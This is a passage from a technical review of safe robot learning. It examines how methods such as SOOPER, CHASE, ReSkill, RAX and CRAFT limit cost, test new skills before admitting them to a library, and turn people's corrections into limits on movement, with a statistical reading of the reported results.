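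Another experiment shows why a fallback that can do the task is useful. The researchers halved the size of the target in a navigation task, which made it harder to find. SAILR with a simple braking backup stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Neither method mastered the task within 200 episodes when it had to learn its new policy from scratch. The old policy therefore helped both as a fallback and as a starting point for the new policy.

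The researchers also varied the strength of the uncertainty penalty on the cart-pole task. Stronger penalties kept the cost within the limit more reliably and reduced performance only modestly. This supports the claim that pessimism makes the method safer, but it also means that someone has to choose the strength of the penalty before knowing how wrong the model is.

The exploration bonus also needed tuning, because the learner did not enlarge the safe set enough when the bonus was too small and used too many episodes on uninformative detours when it was too large. Vignola and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SOOPER, criticize methods of this type for being too conservative and for depending on carefully tuned bonuses. Their algorithm instead requires each policy to gather a minimum amount of information, so it explores only when the policy that looks best would gather less than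 that.

SOOPER was less sensitive to some other conditions. It stayed within the limit with each of three starting policies that differed in caution. It also did so when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. These errors did not fit the theorem's assumption about noise, and the starting policies had been trained without them. The policies were probably cautious enough to stay within the limit despite the errors.

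### The real race car

In the hardware test, the car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. A computer sent it 60 commands per second, and both the motors and the cameras that tracked the car responded with a delay. The starting policy was trained in a simulator based on the car's physics. SOOPER then continued training on the real car, and the researchers repeated the whole process with five random seeds.

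By the end of learning, the car earned about twice as much reward as it had with the starting policy, and the reported cost stayed within the limit throughout. The reward was higher when the car made progress towards the goal and reached it, and lower when its commands were large or jerky, so doubling the reward does not mean that the car drove twice as fast.

In a second version of the experiment, the starting policy came from old data instead of a simulator: 25,000 recorded steps, or roughly ten minutes of driving. SOOPER again improved on the starting policy and met the limit. The researchers had collected the data by running the simulator-trained policy on the real car, so it was not independent of the simulator.

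The results are averages over five seeds. Even if all five training runs stayed within the budget, the chance that another run would exceed it could be as high as 45 percent, using the formula for failure-free runs at 95 percent confidence. The car also drove the same kind of course each time. The experiment is good evidence that the method can work on a fast machine with delays, but it did not validate the final policy for other courses, floors or speeds.

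### What a cost budget allows

SOOPER limits only the expected total cost of an episode, so a budget of 10 allows a policy with a 10 percent chance of a crash costing 90 and no other costs. The running total makes the car drive more cautiously after a costly event, but it cannot undo the event.

A cost limit also allows minor contact. The researchers chose kinetic energy as the cost so that a gentle touch would count much less than a hard collision. That suits a small car among tyres, but the car can meet the constraint and still touch a tyre. For the hospital delivery robot, a cost limit might be reasonable for scuffed walls. It would protect patients poorly, so the hospital would want a limit for them that holds at every moment, like the one in the quadrotor's filter.

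The budget also resets with each episode. With a budget of 10, a robot that practises for 200 episodes may accumulate an expected total cost of up to 2,000 without breaking the rule. An engineer who cares about wear or repeated minor damage would have to choose a smaller budget or limit the number of episodes.

Each episode also requires someone or something to return the robot to its starting position, which is easier on a small track than in a hospital corridor. The A1 walked back without help, but in the balancing task walking back took three times as long as the practice. Wendl and colleagues list two open problems, which are learning without resets and setting limits that hold in particular states with high probability.

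### Checking the starting policy

SOOPER's guarantee also assumes, without testing, that the starting policy is safe. If that policy exceeds the budget on the real car, the car has no safe policy to fall back on.

SOOPER requires the starting policy's cost to be below a particular number, and a good result in a simulator is weak evidence that it is. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of robot arms, tested three policies in matching simulated and real scenes, with 30 trials per policy in each. The policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real arm in all four settings. Simulated and real rates of safe task completion were also closely correlated (0.88), but rates of safety violations were not (0.09). A simulator that can only show which of two policies is safer cannot establish that a policy's cost is below the required number.

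SPiDR's caution makes a safe starting policy more likely, but its guarantee applies to the training procedure and not to the particular policy on the particular robot, as Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. Their method, Dejavu, tests an individual policy before it controls the real robot, using only recordings of an older policy that is already safe.

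The older policy has to choose its actions partly at random, so that it sometimes does what the new one would do. Suppose it swerved when its probability of doing so was 20 percent, and the new policy's would have been 40 percent. Dejavu then doubles the weight of the costs that followed, and it multiplies such ratios along the whole recording. The weighted average estimates the new policy's cost on the real robot. Dejavu approves the policy only if an upper confidence bound on this cost is below the limit. An inaccurate simulator may produce policies that need more data or fail the test, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

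The weights become a problem when the two policies differ a lot. If the ratio were 1.1 at every step, the weight would grow to about 300 after 60 steps, which is one second of driving for the race car. A handful of recordings would then dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess therefore keep the new policy close to the old one during training and assume the weights have a known maximum. A policy that learned a cautious detour in a simulator may differ too much from an existing controller to be tested this way.

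If no safe policy exists yet, the first one has to be safe by design or pass a test on real drives that it controls. Such a test can show that the policy's average cost is low enough, but the robot has to make those drives before anyone knows whether it is. An engineer could reduce the danger by starting at low speed or with soft obstacles, but the result would then apply only to those conditions.

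Dejavu could help check SOOPER's starting policy but not its later ones. Dejavu's guarantee requires that nobody has used the current safe policy's real-world recordings to train or choose the policy under test. SOOPER learns from the real car after every episode, so its later policies would break that condition.

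## Admitting new skills to a robot's library: CHASE and ReSkill

SOOPER improved one policy for one kind of course. A robot that tidies a house needs many skills, and it needs less practice if tasks can share them. But a badly learned skill can spoil every task that uses it. Systems with a shared library therefore need an admission step, in which a new or changed skill must pass separate tests before it enters regular use.

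*CHASE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can learn a missing skill in the middle of a task. The skill enters the library only after it passes tests in situations it was not trained on, even if the robot has already used it to complete the task.

### Learning to open a drawer

Someone asks the robot for a mug, and the robot can't see one. The mug may be in a closed drawer, but the robot has no skill for opening drawers. A general AI model acts as the planner and scores each place the robot could investigate:

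score = information value + η × skill value − λ × cost

The information value is the expected drop in uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the mug is equally likely to be in any of four places, a clear look into one of them has an information value of 0.41. The skill value estimates how many other waiting requests the missing skill would make possible. The cost includes practice, training and testing, and η and λ set how much the skill value and the cost count. The robot may therefore check an open shelf before the drawer, because looking there requires no new skill.

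If the drawer scores highest, the robot searches its library for a skill that applies. Each entry lists the conditions needed at the start, the expected physical effect, a time limit, a test for success and the skill's validated scope, meaning the recorded conditions in which it has passed its tests. Suppose a skill named "open drawer" has passed only on drawers with bar handles, with the robot standing no more than 20 centimetres off-centre. A robot standing 40 centimetres off-centre can move into that range and then use the skill, but if the drawer has a round knob, the skill does not apply, despite its name.

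When no stored skill applies, a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's Astra tries to open the drawer using the robot's permitted commands, within a fixed budget and a limited number of retries. After a failure, the system identifies which stage went wrong and passes the diagnosis to the next attempt, without changing the model's weights. If an attempt succeeds, the robot can immediately look inside and continue the search.

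The system then cuts the recordings into segments, one for each operation. It trains the new policy to imitate a segment only if a check confirms the physical result, in this case that the drawer is open. A segment that passes this check is still used if the robot later drops the mug. Failed and doubtful segments help the system diagnose problems and learn where a skill applies.

Next, the system tests this policy on configurations kept out of training, with different object shapes, starting positions, joints and camera angles. Before the test, the researchers set the criteria for success, duration and execution failures. A policy that fails is reworked or rejected, while one that passes enters the library with a record of its training data and the conditions it supports.

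For the final experiments, the researchers froze the library, the policies, the planner and all thresholds. The robot then used its new skills in further configurations, but the researchers could not use anything from those runs to train or admit a skill. CHASE also trains a separate policy for each operation, so learning to open drawers cannot make the robot worse at removing lids. Other systems similarly keep new skills in separate adapters.

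### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues report the results for individual skills as bounds.

| Operation | Success while exploring | Success in validation | Success in frozen reuse | Total learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer or cabinet | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 75% | At most 30 minutes |
| Lifting an object that blocks the view and putting it back | At least 55% | At least 80% | At least 70% | At most 40 minutes |
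| Removing a lid and returning it | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 75% | At most 30 minutes |

The true rates may be higher, so the table does not show how much a skill improved or declined between stages. If 80 percent was also the pass mark, every admitted skill would reach that figure by definition. The frozen reuse results are more informative because they did not affect which skills were admitted. But those tests stayed within each skill's validated scope, so they don't show how a skill would perform on a very different drawer.

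Learning helped with whole tasks. In three simulated scenes, the robot had to find an object whose location it didn't know, and it lacked a skill it needed. CHASE succeeded in 50 to 80 percent of trials, depending on the scene or configuration, compared with 0 to 10 percent for systems with a fixed library and 20 to 40 percent for a general model that never turned its attempts into stored skills.

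The researchers also removed the check on whether a stored skill applies. Success fell to between 35 and 70 percent, and the longest runs took 40 minutes instead of 30. Both changes would be expected if the robot used skills in unsuitable conditions, but the evidence is fairly limited. With 20 trials per scene, the ranges would correspond to 10 to 16 successes with the check and 7 to 14 without it.

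On a real two-armed robot, CHASE found a hard drive in 60 to 85 percent of trials and an office object such as a pen in 55 to 80 percent. It correctly reported whether a container held the target in 55 to 85 percent. These tests measured searching, which a robot can do well using skills it already has. A version with hypothesis-driven search but no ability to learn scored 50 to 75, 45 to 70 and 40 to 65 percent on the same three tasks, respectively. Wang and colleagues note that a successful container inspection does not establish that the robot learned anything.

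### What an 80 percent pass means

The table gives no trial counts, but suppose a drawer skill succeeds in 16 of 20 validation trials. The 3/n rule applies only when no trial fails, so statisticians would often use the Wilson interval instead, which puts the skill's success rate between 58 and 92 percent at 95 percent confidence. With 160 successes in 200 trials, the interval would narrow to between 74 and 85 percent. If the engineers wanted the lower end to exceed 80 percent after only 20 trials, the skill would have to succeed in all 20.

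*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) describes a library that ranks its skills by such bounds. The library counts each skill's uses and successes, sorts skills into three reliability tiers and can demote a verified skill after sustained poor performance. A skill with three successes in three uses has a Wilson lower bound of 44 percent, so it would rank below one with 16 successes in 20.

Repeated testing can let a weak skill through, as can picking the best of many versions. A skill with a true success rate of 60 percent has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in at least 16 of 20 trials. Over five rounds of fresh trials, if the changes between rounds don't improve the skill, its chance of passing at least once is about 23 percent. If every round uses the same configurations, the system may tailor the skill to them. Frozen reuse can reveal both problems, but only after the skill has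 been admitted.

How much a 20 percent failure rate matters depends on the consequences of each failure. If the robot's fingers slip off the handle, it can try again, and at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 96 percent of the time. A second attempt does not help if the robot pulls the drawer out and drops it on someone's foot. The failure rate also matters more in long tasks, since three skills that each work 80 percent of the time will all work in only 51 percent of runs without retries.

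A successful opening can still be an "unsafe success", for example if the robot's elbow knocks a glass off the counter. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write robot programs, describes a benchmark that checks safety rules throughout simulated runs. Tabletop policies with success rates above 90 percent were unsafe in 18 to 28 percent of runs. In kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 percent of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

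An admission test therefore needs its own limit on harm, but a limit on collisions alone would not be enough either. In *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on a simulated task in which an arm pushed a moving cube past a moving obstacle. The method with the lowest collision rate, 3 percent, completed the task in only 5 percent of runs. Their own method collided in 5 percent of runs and succeeded in 89 percent.

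### When the judge is wrong

The quality of CHASE's training data depends on the check that decides whether the drawer opened. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 AI detectors tested on robot-arm tasks had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. If a detector recognised 77 percent of each and 60 of 100 attempts succeeded, it would accept about 46 successes and 9 failures, so roughly one in six training examples would show a failure. Checking a drawer is probably easier, since a depth camera can measure how far it has moved.

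A wrong judgement does more damage once the robot stores it in memory. In one experiment described in the survey, an AI agent had to build its own success detector for simulated tasks. It calibrated a placement check on 16 runs. The check then marked 699 later runs as successful, and 91 percent of those results were wrong. The system stored them as facts, and the agent finished with a score of 4.6 percent, while two other agents with the same setup scored 15.5 and 23.6 percent.

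Several systems therefore separate learning from admission. In *ASPIRE* (2026), AI agents repair robot programs and propose lessons for a shared library. According to *Skeptic* (2026), a later system based on the same approach, an independent verifier in ASPIRE tries to reproduce each repair from its description. *Skeptic* keeps this check and adds a minimum score for the program that produced the lesson:

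admit if score ≥ τ and the verifier finds the repair sound

The threshold τ excludes reproducible repairs that come from programs that usually fail their tasks. A separate service handles admission, so the learning agents can read the library but cannot change it.

He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Skill2Real*, measured whether an admission step helps. Their system tests every proposed change to the skill library in 25 simulated runs with starting conditions not used in training, and checks whether the changed library performs worse than the old one. After learning on one set of simulated tasks, the full system completed 56.3 percent of runs on unseen longer tasks, compared with 43 percent for a version that skipped these tests. Both had the same number of training runs, but the full system also had the validation runs, so the comparison does not show how best to use a fixed amount of simulation.

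The researchers then used the simulation-trained library on a real arm without further learning. The arm opened a drawer, put an object inside and closed the drawer in 10 of 20 trials. It never succeeded without the library, so this is clear progress, but the success rate (Wilson interval 30 to 70 percent) is far below what most people would accept in a kitchen.

### ReSkill: testing a change in the whole task

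CHASE's experiments mostly concern new skills. *ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what happens when a stored skill needs to change. In its system, an AI coding agent writes a program for each task as a graph of stages, such as finding an object, grasping it and putting it down. Each stage has entry and completion conditions and a limit on retries. If the robot cannot see enough to judge the result, the stage returns "unknown", which does not count as success.

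Every skill in the library records the states from which it may start, its stopping conditions and its version. For a new task, the agent starts from the existing program whose skill requirements are closest to those of the new task. It can copy a validated skill with its settings and checks, and rewrite it where necessary. In four tasks added during development, 39 percent of the task-specific functions were exact copies of functions from other tasks.

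When the same fault keeps occurring, the agent revises the responsible skill and first tests it on the layouts where it failed. The complete task program then goes through several rounds of tests:

- three development layouts, as a quick screen;
- the full development set, usually eight layouts;
- two further groups of layouts, to check that the change works more widely;
- a direct comparison with the current version on layouts hidden from the agents that write the code.

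If two versions are within four successes of each other in 64 runs, the system reruns both at least twice on the layouts where their results differ.

Putting a tape measure, hammer, wrench and pliers into matching slots shows why the whole task has to be tested. The table shows one line of development on the same 40 simulated layouts.

| Round | Main change | Successes in 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Starting point for this comparison | 20 |
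| 7 | Better grasp points and a second attempt at seating a tool | 24 |
| 10 | Check each tool after placing it and grasp it again if necessary | 33 |
| 11 | Stop lowering the pliers on contact | 26, rejected |
| 12 | Also press the pliers down by a fixed distance | 27, rejected |
| 13 | Return to round 10, then measure tilt and correct it | 35 |
| 14 | Press down the raised side of a tilted tool | 37 |
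| 15 | Keep the tool's direction steady, react to smaller tilts and allow a second press | 38 |

Stopping on contact was a sensible response to a problem with the pliers, but it made the complete task less reliable. Across all ten simulated tasks, Sun and colleagues could compare success before and after 317 revisions, and only 150 of the revisions raised success. A system that kept every plausible repair would therefore have kept many that did not help.

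Tests of individual stages missed many of the remaining faults. Late in development, the tool-storage program failed in 26 of 202 runs, and in 24 of those failures every stage had passed its own check.

The final programs succeeded in an average of 83.6 percent of recorded runs across the ten tasks. Sun and colleagues say that this figure includes runs used to choose the programs, so it measures performance during development and is not an independent validation. Their tests on a real robot are better evidence because they froze the programs and fixed the success criteria beforehand. For eight other tasks, they rebuilt the real scenes in a simulator and developed the programs there. The programs then succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones.

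Six of the 18 real-world failures began with perception errors, such as a reflection that hid part of an object, which caused later skills to start from the wrong state. Four more happened because one stage ended too early or too late. Recording a skill's entry conditions helps only if the robot can tell whether they hold. In simulation, one tool-storage program succeeded in 41 of 47 runs with accurate depth measurements, while another version succeeded in 2 of 32 with less accurate ones. A skill's validated scope should include sensor quality as well as object size.

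### RAX: changing a skill between uses

In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent practise directly on real robots with a system called RAX. A skill enters the library only after it has worked without supervision. Before adding it, RAX checks the program's structure, its starting command and the evidence that it worked. A single clean run could meet the requirement for unsupervised success, but the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate would still be 95 percent.

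The longest test used a wheeled robot with two arms. It had to move an office chair, stack two cups, put them in a basket with a banana, lift the basket onto a cabinet, push the chair back and put a box on the cabinet. It already had skills for the chair, cups, basket and box from earlier practice. The robot completed the sequence in all three trials, but the agent judged success from camera images, and a human operator reset the scene and gave advice.

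After two failed attempts to grasp the chair, the agent changed the stored skill to reach 4 centimetres deeper. It updated the library after every trial, which lets the robot use what it has just learned. However, the library's checks do not require the changed skill to pass again on the chair positions the old version could handle. A deeper grasp might work on this chair but push over a lighter one. In ReSkill, the new version would have to perform at least as well as the old one across a set of layouts before replacing it.

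RAX did test some changes more carefully. In another task, the robot had to find a cube hidden under a cup. When the operator hid the cube in a new way, the program stopped because it could not find the covering cup. The agent wrote a new detector and checked it against current and past sensor recordings before the robot continued. For a task with an air fryer, the agent asked the operator to move and turn the fryer between runs, which shifted it by up to 7 centimetres and turned its handle by up to 18 degrees. The program worked unattended in every new position except one, which revealed two errors that the agent fixed.

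The agent cannot change the software that enforces the robot's physical limits. That software rejects any command that would take the robot outside its workspace, exceed a joint limit or make the robot hit itself. These limits did not stop the base from striking a cabinet during a turn the agent had planned. The agent began checking the area the base would sweep through before each move only after this collision.

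### Which other tasks need a retest

If several tasks call the same stored skill, repairing it for one task can break another. Copying a skill, as ReSkill often does, limits this risk, but any later repair to the original then has to be made in the copies too.

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep shared skills in *RoboRSI* and try to limit the effects of each change. Their system traces a failure to the earliest step that went wrong and allows changes only to the part of the program responsible for that step. It then checks for new problems using recent successes and failures from every task that calls the changed part.

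In one simulated comparison, a repair had to pass tests of the basic skill and complete the whole task in two runs with different starting conditions. The restricted repair changed 50 lines and succeeded in both runs. Two unrestricted repairs changed 104 and 63 lines, and each failed one run. This supports keeping repairs small, but with only two successful runs, the upper bound on the restricted repair's failure rate is still 78 percent.

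On a real cleaning robot, two revisions had to pass existing regression tests and a replay of the four most recent runs. A replay can show whether new code would have recognised a bin in an old camera image, but not whether a new arm movement would have knocked the bin over, because the recording contains only the results of the old movement.

### Learning small corrections around a fixed skill

A stricter approach leaves the skill itself alone and lets the robot learn only a correction to it. Abuibaid, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Strategy for Composite Robot Assembly Skill Adaptation*, used this for a simulated arm that puts a square peg into a hole. They divided the job into aligning the peg and inserting it. Each skill has conditions that must hold before it starts, while it runs and when it finishes. A conventional controller calculates the basic command, and a learned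 policy adds to it:

u = u_nom + u_rl

u_nom is the basic command and u_rl is the correction. The robot starts with a controller that already moves the peg roughly where it should go, so it has less to learn than it would from scratch. The order of the skills stays the same. The end condition for alignment is the start condition for insertion, so engineers can test a retrained alignment skill against a requirement they already have. In the simulation, the corrected controller outperformed the original.

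The restriction would support a stronger safety argument if the correction had a fixed maximum. For example, if the basic controller pushed with at most 10 newtons and the correction could add at most 2, the command could never exceed 12. Abuibaid and colleagues don't state a maximum. Their policy also adjusts the controller's gains and chooses whether to control position or force in each direction, so it changes part of the supposedly fixed controller. In training, the reward subtracts 80 points for a collision and adds 500 for a completed insertion, so a policy can collide and still score well.

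Haque and colleagues provide better evidence that restricting changes helps a robot learn. Their arm starts from one demonstrated movement, described by 15 points in time with six values each. The policy adjusts five neighbouring points at a time, so it chooses 30 numbers at once instead of the 90 needed to adapt the whole movement. It smooths each change across those points, and an extra term in training rewards it for keeping the demonstrated speed and direction.

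The test used a robot arm that had to hook one of two moving bars off a conveyor without hitting the other bar or the rollers.

| Test | Method | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 100 runs | Whole movement at once | 78% | 11% |
| Simulation, 100 runs | Five points at a time | 98% | 1% |
| Real arm, 10 runs | Whole movement at once | 50% | 20% |
| Real arm, 10 runs | Five points at a time | 90% | 10% |

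The method that changed the whole movement also lacked the smoothing, so the smaller steps may not explain all of the difference in results. Haque and colleagues say their method does not formally guarantee safety, and one collision in ten real runs would be too many for most factories.

Small corrections also cannot add an approach that the original skill lacks. In a separate peg task, the RAX agent had to fit metal pegs into holes with only 0.1 millimetres of clearance. It succeeded by tilting each peg, inserting one corner first and then turning the peg upright while pushing gently. A robot that could make only small changes to a straight insertion might never find that solution, and its engineers would have to build the tilt into the fixed skill.

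## Limits set by people's words: CRAFT and language-conditioned safety filters

A skill can pass every test in its library and still do something that the people around the robot don't want. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that brings someone a glass of water and sets it down beside a laptop, near the table's edge. The person says, "Not there," which could mean too close to the laptop or too close to the edge. The difference doesn't matter while the table stays as it is. But if the laptop later moves to the middle, the original spot is fine if the person was worried about the laptop and still forbidden if they were worried about the edge.

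Zhang and colleagues use "reach" to mean the situations to which a correction applies. A robot will repeat the mistake in the next room if it gives the correction too little reach, and will avoid places nobody objects to if it gives too much. It can't learn the right reach by practising, because it can put the glass down without spilling whether or not people object to the place.

### What the robot learns from "no"

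CRAFT freezes the robot's physical skills. The learning part only proposes which of the permitted actions to take, and a separate supervisor sends the command. CRAFT separately records whether the movement worked, whether the action was acceptable and whether the whole task succeeded, marking each as true, false or unknown. If a glass slips out of the gripper, the movement has failed, but it stays unknown whether the spot where the robot meant to place it was acceptable, so the robot does not wrongly learn to avoid that spot.

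Rules that the site has declared are kept in a separate store and apply to every learning method. Neither a learned proposal nor a successful movement can relax or remove them. If a household has declared that drinks must stay 30 centimetres from the laptop, ten placements at 20 centimetres without a complaint would not change that rule. Zhang and colleagues had built only part of this store, and their experiments measure how well the robot learns unstated requirements, not how well the store protects declared ones.

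### The scope ladder

CRAFT's method for choosing the reach of a correction is called the scope ladder. If the person has already judged the same action in a nearly identical scene, memory decides. "Nearly identical" means that numerical summaries of the two camera images differ by less than 0.01 on a standard measure of distance. In other scenes, the ladder combines three predictions of whether an action is acceptable:

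- a list of about 1,800 possible rules, based on features such as an object's colour, its position or the free space around it;
- a simple statistical model, which can learn some patterns that no rule on the list expresses;
- a vote among the three most similar scenes in memory.

After each verdict, the computer multiplies the probability of every rule that agrees with it by 0.95 and of every other rule by 0.05, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For the glass, suppose the list has only three rules, all equally likely at first: keep drinks away from the laptop, keep them away from the edge, or put them anywhere. After "Not there", the laptop and edge rules each have a probability of about 49 percent.

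With the laptop now in the middle, the old spot by the edge and a new spot beside the laptop each have a 51 percent chance of being acceptable. The robot may ask a question when its best option has a 25 to 75 percent chance of being acceptable, and the person's answer covers every option in the scene. If the person accepts the spot by the edge and rejects the one beside the laptop, the probability of the laptop rule rises to 99 percent.

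The ladder weights the three predictors by how well they predicted past verdicts. Each predictor starts with a fixed weight. After each verdict, the computer multiplies the predictor's weight by the probability it had given that verdict beforehand. This invented example shows the weights after four verdicts.

| Predictor | Starting weight | Probability given to each verdict | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
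| Rule list | 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Statistical model | 0.2 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Memory | 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.58 |

The robot gives memory priority over the rules in familiar scenes because it can otherwise rely too heavily on rules that have worked well elsewhere. If it misjudges an object's position, a rule may lead it to repeat an action that the person has already rejected in the same scene.

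### Results on simulated sites

The main study used 150 simulated sites with 36 scored jobs each. The computer chose actions from rendered scenes without moving a robot, and a program supplied the verdicts, which were always correct. An acceptable action earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and holding off scored 0. When the method was allowed to ask questions, it could ask at most three per site, and each question lowered its score by 0.5 points.

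| Method | Score per job, new scenes | Score per job, many repeated scenes | Wrong actions per 100 jobs, new scenes | Jobs held off out of 36, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious memory | 0.408 | 0.474 | 6.2 | 16.9 |
| Ordinary memory | 0.490 | 0.597 | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| Scope ladder | 0.564 | 0.650 | 12.4 | 6.8 |
| Ordinary memory with questions | 0.532 | 0.651 | 13.0 | 6.1 |
| Scope ladder with questions | 0.583 | 0.681 | 11.1 | 6.2 |

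When neither could ask questions, the ladder scored 0.074 points per job more than ordinary memory in new scenes, with a 95 percent interval from 0.042 to 0.108. When both could, the ladder asked 1.65 questions per site and ordinary memory asked 2.79. In a separate study of the components, the rules helped most in new scenes, while giving memory priority helped most in repeated ones.

Perception errors lowered the score more than the ladder raised it. When the researchers supplied the true positions and colours of objects in new scenes to a version without memory, its score rose from 0.551 to 0.682.

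The scoring also favours methods that act often, because one acceptable action cancels out one wrong action. Cautious memory, which acts only when it finds a close enough match, made half as many wrong actions as the ladder but did not act on nearly half the jobs. Based on the table, it would outscore the ladder in new scenes if the penalty for a wrong action were more than about 3.5 points. With a 10-point penalty, both would score worse than a robot that never acted. A robot designed for such penalties would act only when it was much more than 50 percent sure.

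Zhang and colleagues ran a study with a tenfold penalty for harm, but it failed its own validity check because one method's results depended on an uncontrolled random seed. They write, "we make no safety claim". The ladder's error rate may be tolerable for a glass near a laptop if people correct the robot, but the site would need a declared rule for a knife near a hand.

### Language-model agents and changed rules

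A language model can also work out what a correction means. Zhang and colleagues compared the ladder with two language-model agents in a physics simulation, where a robot had to push one of several objects on a table. The first agent kept examples and notes on possible rules. The second was adapted from *CarryOn* (2026), a robot-assistance system that keeps and revises memories of its user and surroundings. In three of the six job sequences, the hidden requirement changed without notice.

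| Comparison | Method | Jobs completed acceptably, of 120 | Wrong actions started | Optional questions | Acceptable after a rule change, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Scope ladder | 96 | 13 | 6 | 21 |
| First | Agent with examples and notes | 94 | 9 | 11 | 23 |
| Second | Scope ladder | 96 | 12 | 7 | 17 |
| Second | *CarryOn* adaptation | 90 | 9 | 17 | 22 |

Both agents took fewer wrong actions and handled changed rules better, but they asked more questions. They also missed the 60-second decision deadline on seven and nine jobs, respectively, so the completion figures partly measure speed. Six sequences are too few to establish which method is better. A third agent, adapted from DROC, an earlier system that learns from corrections, completed 93 jobs with 13 wrong actions and 12 questions.

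An earlier demonstration shows why a changed rule is difficult for the ladder. A simulated arm had learned to put a bowl on a white plate, and then the requirement changed to a blue plate. The arm made three wrong placements and never asked for help, because its confidence in the white plate fell only to about 84 percent, still above the 75 percent threshold below which it would ask. A method that removes outdated approvals from memory closed only about 5 percent of the gap to perfect performance after a change.

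### When one correction changes several considerations

In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, Lee, Dennler and colleagues (2026) let a language model directly decide how far a person's instruction extends. When a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the system can add the laptop to the things the robot considers, extend the concern to all electronics, and stop considering a wooden bowl that no longer seems relevant. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much each remaining consideration matters.

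In seven simple navigation tests, this method scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 means the best possible route. A method that could only add considerations scored as low as 0.59. Twelve people who typed corrections for a simulated robot arm rated this method better than two alternatives at interpreting what they meant.

The language model relies on common sense, which works for coffee and electronics but fails for personal or unusual preferences. The system also does not distinguish "stay away" from "stay even further away". Dropping considerations is useful for a preference about where to carry coffee, but it would be risky for a safety rule, because a warning about the laptop could lead the robot to stop considering something else.

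### Turning a sentence into a limit on movement

CRAFT uses feedback to choose an action, such as where to put the glass. A safety filter must apply a limit to each movement on the way there. Adding the limit to the policy's instructions may not be enough. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) shows an example in which π0.5 was told to open a drawer without touching anything else, but it picked up a bowl and put it on top of the drawer.

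An earlier method keeps the limit outside the policy. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) let a person tell a wheeled robot, "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model finds the area in the camera image, and depth measurements place it on the floor map. The computer adds the area to the forbidden states and updates a reachability filter like the quadrotor's, starting from the previous calculation to save time.

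The real robot stayed out of the taped area and took 26 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 18 seconds for a planner that drove through the area. In simulation, one update took 3 seconds, during which a robot at its top speed of 1 metre per second could travel 3 metres. When the instruction came too late for the robot to avoid the area completely, it could only leave as quickly as possible.

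The wording also changed the size of the forbidden zone. For the same workout area, "floormat and weights" produced a zone 0.83 times the correct size, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the correct size, which covered most of the room.

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) adds a step in which a language model turns each instruction into a short record that people can inspect, with the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speed. GPT-4o produced the correct record in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. In simulation, the robot reached its goal while obeying the instruction in 92 percent of runs for limits such as "avoid going beneath the table" and 90 percent for "move slowly near the sofa".

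When given vague warnings, such as "be extra careful near stairs", the robot succeeded in only 60 percent of runs. It never broke those instructions, but it ran out of time in the other runs because it had marked too large an area or the filter kept overriding its route.

### One learned filter for many instructions

Tabbara and colleagues trained a single neural network to handle different instructions without a new reachability calculation for each. Its inputs come from the part of π0.5 that processes camera images, words and the arm's position together. During training, the instruction named the objects to avoid, and the simulator supplied their true distances from the arm. The network learned to estimate the smallest future safety margin after each action.

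When a proposed action's value is too low, the filter tries variations and selects the closest one that passes. If none passes, it uses the action its safety policy ranks highest. The researchers tested the camera-based version on 50 simulated scenes per task.

| Task | Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block past objects | Runs with a collision | 76% | 46% |
| | Successful runs | 100% | 40% |
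| Wiping a table among objects | Runs with a collision | 84% | 72% |
| | Dirt removed | 62% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks | Runs in the right order | 0% | 80% |
| | Complete stacks | 0% | 52% |
| Stacking four blocks | Runs in the right order | 0% | 64% |
| | Complete stacks | 0% | 0% |

The stacking controller was designed to always reach for the wrong block first, so its scores of zero are intentional. The filter clearly used the instruction in that task, but it often left the gripper where the controller could not grasp the block. In the wiping task, the filter prevented few collisions and stopped the robot from doing almost all of the cleaning. Better perception would not solve everything, since a version given the true object positions still collided in 46 percent of the block-moving runs.

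The researchers tested whether the filter was avoiding everything by steering the arm towards either an object named in the instruction or an unnamed one. In the block-moving task, the arm hit the named object in 26 percent of runs and touched the unnamed one in 74 percent. With objects the filter had not seen in training, such as a moka pot, the figures were 52 and 60 percent, so naming the object made little difference. The filter worked better with new block colours. It kept the right order in 82 percent of runs with three blocks, but only 44 percent with four.

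The method also needs a reliable way to recognise a failure during training. A simulator can measure the distance to a bottle, but it is harder to write a formula for "don't leave the container unstable". Tabbara and colleagues tested how well eleven vision-language models could judge whether the robot had touched or disturbed an object it was told to avoid. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56 percent of the failures.

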